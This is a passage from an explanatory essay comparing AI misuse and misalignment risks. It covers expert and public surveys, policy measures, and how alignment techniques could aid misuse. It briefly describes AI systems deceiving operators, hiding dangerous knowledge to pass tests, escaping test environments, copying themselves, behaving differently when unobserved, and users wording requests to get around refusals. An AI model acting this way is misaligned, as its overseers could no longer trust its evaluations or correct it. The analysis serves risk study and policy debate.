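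The Delphi results roughly indicate how much precautions could reduce each risk. Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe were 9 points lower with precautions for weapons and cyberattacks, and 8 points lower for misalignment. By the formula for priorities given earlier, the two would deserve almost equal effort if their catastrophes were equally severe. But a risk that starts higher has more room to fall, and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which precautions would work, so each expert may have imagined a different set.

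How likely forecasters think one risk is relative to another can change a lot with the severity of the outcome. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.1% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, nearly three times the 0.8% they gave engineered pathogens. For extinction, they gave AI 0.38%, nearly 40 times the 0.01% they gave engineered pathogens. These two categories match misalignment and misuse only loosely, since people could cause an AI disaster on purpose and could engineer a pathogen without AI.

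Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argues that improbable dangers can still deserve attention. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, he notes that the worst risks from new technology are likely to be novel and rare, so there will be little data about them and scientists who raise them may lose their colleagues' respect. But investigating a false warning does little harm compared with dismissing a true one, which could be disastrous. Even a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, 20 times as many as a 20% chance of killing 2 million.

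But nobody can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.001% chance when there are no past cases. At 0.001%, the expected deaths fall to 80,000, and the smaller disaster becomes the higher priority. Anyone can also invent a danger with a tiny probability and unlimited harm. Price's argument is therefore a better reason to investigate a risk than to give it most of the budget. It does not automatically favour misalignment either, since an engineered virus might also kill billions.

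Probability neglect is harder to diagnose when the possible harm is extreme. A voter who would demand the same measures whether the chance of an AI takeover was 1% or 10% may be ignoring the odds, or may think both figures are unacceptably high for a danger that could kill everyone.

### Comparisons on a common scale

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* reports a survey in which 400 registered American voters and 120 experts who had published at leading machine-learning conferences rated the same risks. Voters generally gave higher ratings than experts. The difference was especially large for misuse, which voters rated as more damaging and more likely than other risks.

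Voters also rated existential risks as more likely, relative to the other risks, than experts did. In the researchers' model, this gap was about twice as large as the gap for misuse (0.66 compared with 0.32), though the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. So although the misuse gap looks like evidence that stories about terrorists have distorted the public's priorities, voters hadn't overlooked the largest dangers in favour of misuse. Both groups thought existential catastrophes were less likely than economic or ethical harms but more damaging.

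The researchers don't say which group was wrong. Voters may have overreacted to emotive subjects such as terrorism, or experts may have played down dangers that their own work could cause. The experts were also an unusual group, since the researchers emailed 8,000 people to recruit the 120. The study dates from 2024, before the Hugging Face incident and the public warnings of 2026. Its category of existential risks is also not the same as misalignment.

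We can compare official attention with the Delphi estimates more directly, because Hung and colleagues sorted US federal documents into the same 24 categories. About three times as many documents mention weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm as mention AI pursuing its own goals, but the experts thought the weapons category only about 1.2 times as likely to cause a catastrophe. If governments should divide their attention in proportion to these probabilities, the US government is giving too little attention to AI pursuing its own goals.

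By the same standard, concentrated power is even more neglected. The experts gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe, but only 3% of the documents mention it. People complain that attention to misuse crowds out other risks, and a campaigner who wants attention for misalignment could therefore face the same complaint.

The attention a document gives a danger doesn't have to match the danger's probability, though. A government may write less about a danger because it has no useful policy to propose, or because one law can cover several dangers at once. Most of the documents also predate the experts' estimates, so they can't reflect what the experts had learned by late 2025.

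### How reliable is the experts' order?

Experts may be subject to the same biases as everyone else. Besides rating severity, all 272 members of the Delphi panel chose the three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by concentrated power at 23.5%. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked 8th of the 24 risks by concern but only 20th by severity.

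Saeri and colleagues suggest that some experts chose prominent risks outside their expertise, or considered harms that the severity scale did not capture. The first round took place in September 2025, shortly after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death. That case could have made overreliance come to mind more easily, but nobody asked the experts whether it had. Also, all the experts chose their top concerns, but only those who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity, so the two rankings come from different groups.

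The severity scale may favour misuse because, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, experts may find it easier to picture a security threat reaching the top level than a gradual social change doing so. If so, vividness may have influenced the expert estimates we would use to judge whether it misleads the public.

The wording of a question can also affect experts' answers about loss of control. In Katja Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median chance of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%. Other researchers in the survey were asked for the chance of this happening because humans were unable to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. This is the conjunction fallacy again, since the second outcome is only one form of the first. Mentioning loss of control may have made the second group think of a way this could happen that they hadn't considered.

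An average can also hide serious disagreement. If half of the experts gave misalignment a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other half gave it 32%, the average would be 17%, a figure none of them believed. The Delphi experts disagreed widely about misalignment. Some said AI systems don't have goals of their own, while others thought a failure could quickly become catastrophic. Experts estimating the risk of cyberattacks can at least start from records of past damage.

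Estimates depend as much on which experts are asked as on the question. The self-selected Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed gave far higher estimates than the AI researchers Grace surveyed. Members of the Delphi panel specialised in AI's dangers, and some had nominated themselves, so their estimates may be higher than those of other AI experts.

Whether the public looks alarmist can depend on which experts it is compared with, and jobs are a good example. In an April 2025 Pew Research Center report, 56% of American adults were extremely or very concerned about AI causing job losses, compared with 25% of AI experts, so the public seems to worry too much by that standard. But the Delphi panel gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions, higher than its figure for misalignment. Given that panel's estimates, people who put job losses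 ahead of an AI takeover have a reasonable case.

Forecasters with good records tend to give lower estimates than specialists. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though the tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths rather than one million. The difference in thresholds explains some of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

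Lower estimates aren't necessarily more accurate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, most experts didn't expect AI to match a team of top virologists on laboratory problems until after 2030. Tests suggested that a model had already done so by April 2025.

### Measures that help with both dangers

Even if people worry too much about misuse, their worry could make them safer from misalignment, depending on what they ask governments and companies to do.

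Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think several measures would plausibly reduce both dangers. Independent experts could assess systems before release, and courts could hold developers liable for harm. Developers could be required to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies that rent out computing power could check who their customers are. Making companies and countries less inclined to race would also help, because racing encourages them to cut corners on every kind of safety.

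Incident reporting should work in a similar way, because officials can learn both from a system that helped a criminal and from one that escaped its test environment. Other measures are more specialised.

| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Show whether a system could help an attacker | Show how much damage it could do by itself |
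| Incident reporting | Reveals how criminals use AI | Reveals when systems deceive or escape |
| Security for model weights | Stops thieves from copying the system | Makes it harder for the system to copy itself |
| Checks on synthetic DNA orders | Stop some attackers from getting materials | Could block a system that tried to order them |
| Filters on users' requests | Block some dangerous requests | Do little if nobody made a dangerous request |
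| Tests for unintended goals | Do little to stop a malicious user | Look for a system that behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching |

Checks on DNA orders might stop a misaligned AI system as well as terrorists. In both *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable, the AI attacks people with engineered diseases. It would have to get the materials from somewhere, and a supplier that checks every order could refuse a dangerous one without knowing whether the customer was a person.

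Tests before release help with both dangers only if testers look for both. A company could ask its model hundreds of questions about viruses, find that it refuses them all, and never check whether it would deceive its operators. Legislators who had heard only about terrorists might consider that enough testing.

Misalignment can make tests for misuse unreliable. A misaligned system might hide its knowledge of viruses so that its developers would release it, and the testers would wrongly conclude that it couldn't help a terrorist. So even someone who cares only about terrorism has a reason to want tests for deception.

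Both dangers also give governments a reason to regulate the companies that build the most powerful systems. The Delphi experts held these companies and governments mainly responsible for nearly all 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues point out that one model could help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so safeguards on the model could reduce several risks. But a company that slows down to add safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that voluntary action is therefore not enough and that governments need enforceable rules.

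Fear of misuse could also worsen the risks of both misuse and misalignment. A minister who has heard that a hostile country might attack with AI might support safety tests, but might equally want to build more powerful systems before that country does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's point about racing suggests that the second response would increase both risks.

### How alignment could make misuse easier

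Some measures against misalignment may increase the danger from misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that a person who wants to use an AI system for a long, complicated crime needs it to follow instructions reliably. If the system pursues its own goals instead, the plan will probably fail. Techniques that make a system predictable and obedient solve this problem for criminals as well as honest users.

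One such technique is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind those people prefer. Companies use it to make models helpful and honest and to make them refuse dangerous requests. But users often find wording that gets around the refusals, and anyone who can retrain the model may be able to remove them cheaply, leaving a model that still follows instructions well.

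*Representation engineering* has a similar problem. Developers find patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them, so the same method can make a model more honest or more deceptive. Ordinary users usually can't do this because they can't access the model's internals, but its developers can, and so can anyone who steals the weights or downloads them after a company publishes them.

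Another common aim is to build systems whose goals people can correct. This would help a company that discovered it had given its system the wrong goal, but it would also help a dictator who took over the company and wanted to give the system a new one.

In theory, developers could avoid the conflict by aligning a system with everyone's interests, so that it refused to help one group harm another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt this would be enough in practice, because whoever controls the system could use the same techniques to replace its goals. They accept that a very capable system might resist, but such a system is also harder to correct if its goals turn out to be wrong.

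Their argument is tentative and covers only a few techniques in a field that changes quickly. It also doesn't establish how much alignment research affects misuse. Companies would probably develop many of the same techniques even if nobody worried about a takeover, because customers pay for obedient models. In that case, extra money for alignment research might add little to the danger from terrorists while still reducing the danger from misalignment.

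Publishing a model's weights gives criminals a copy that nobody can take back, but it also lets independent researchers study the model for signs of misalignment and keeps a few companies from controlling all the most powerful systems. A government that thought only about terrorists might ban the practice without considering what safety researchers would lose.

Alignment may still be worth the added risk of misuse, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't recommend abandoning it. They suggest more research on approaches that might avoid this trade-off. One is robustness, which includes making a model's behaviour stable enough that clever wording can't change it. Another is *AI control*, in which developers monitor and restrict a system on the assumption that it may be working against them. These external restrictions don't make the system more obedient, so they wouldn't make a stolen system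 more reliable for the thief.
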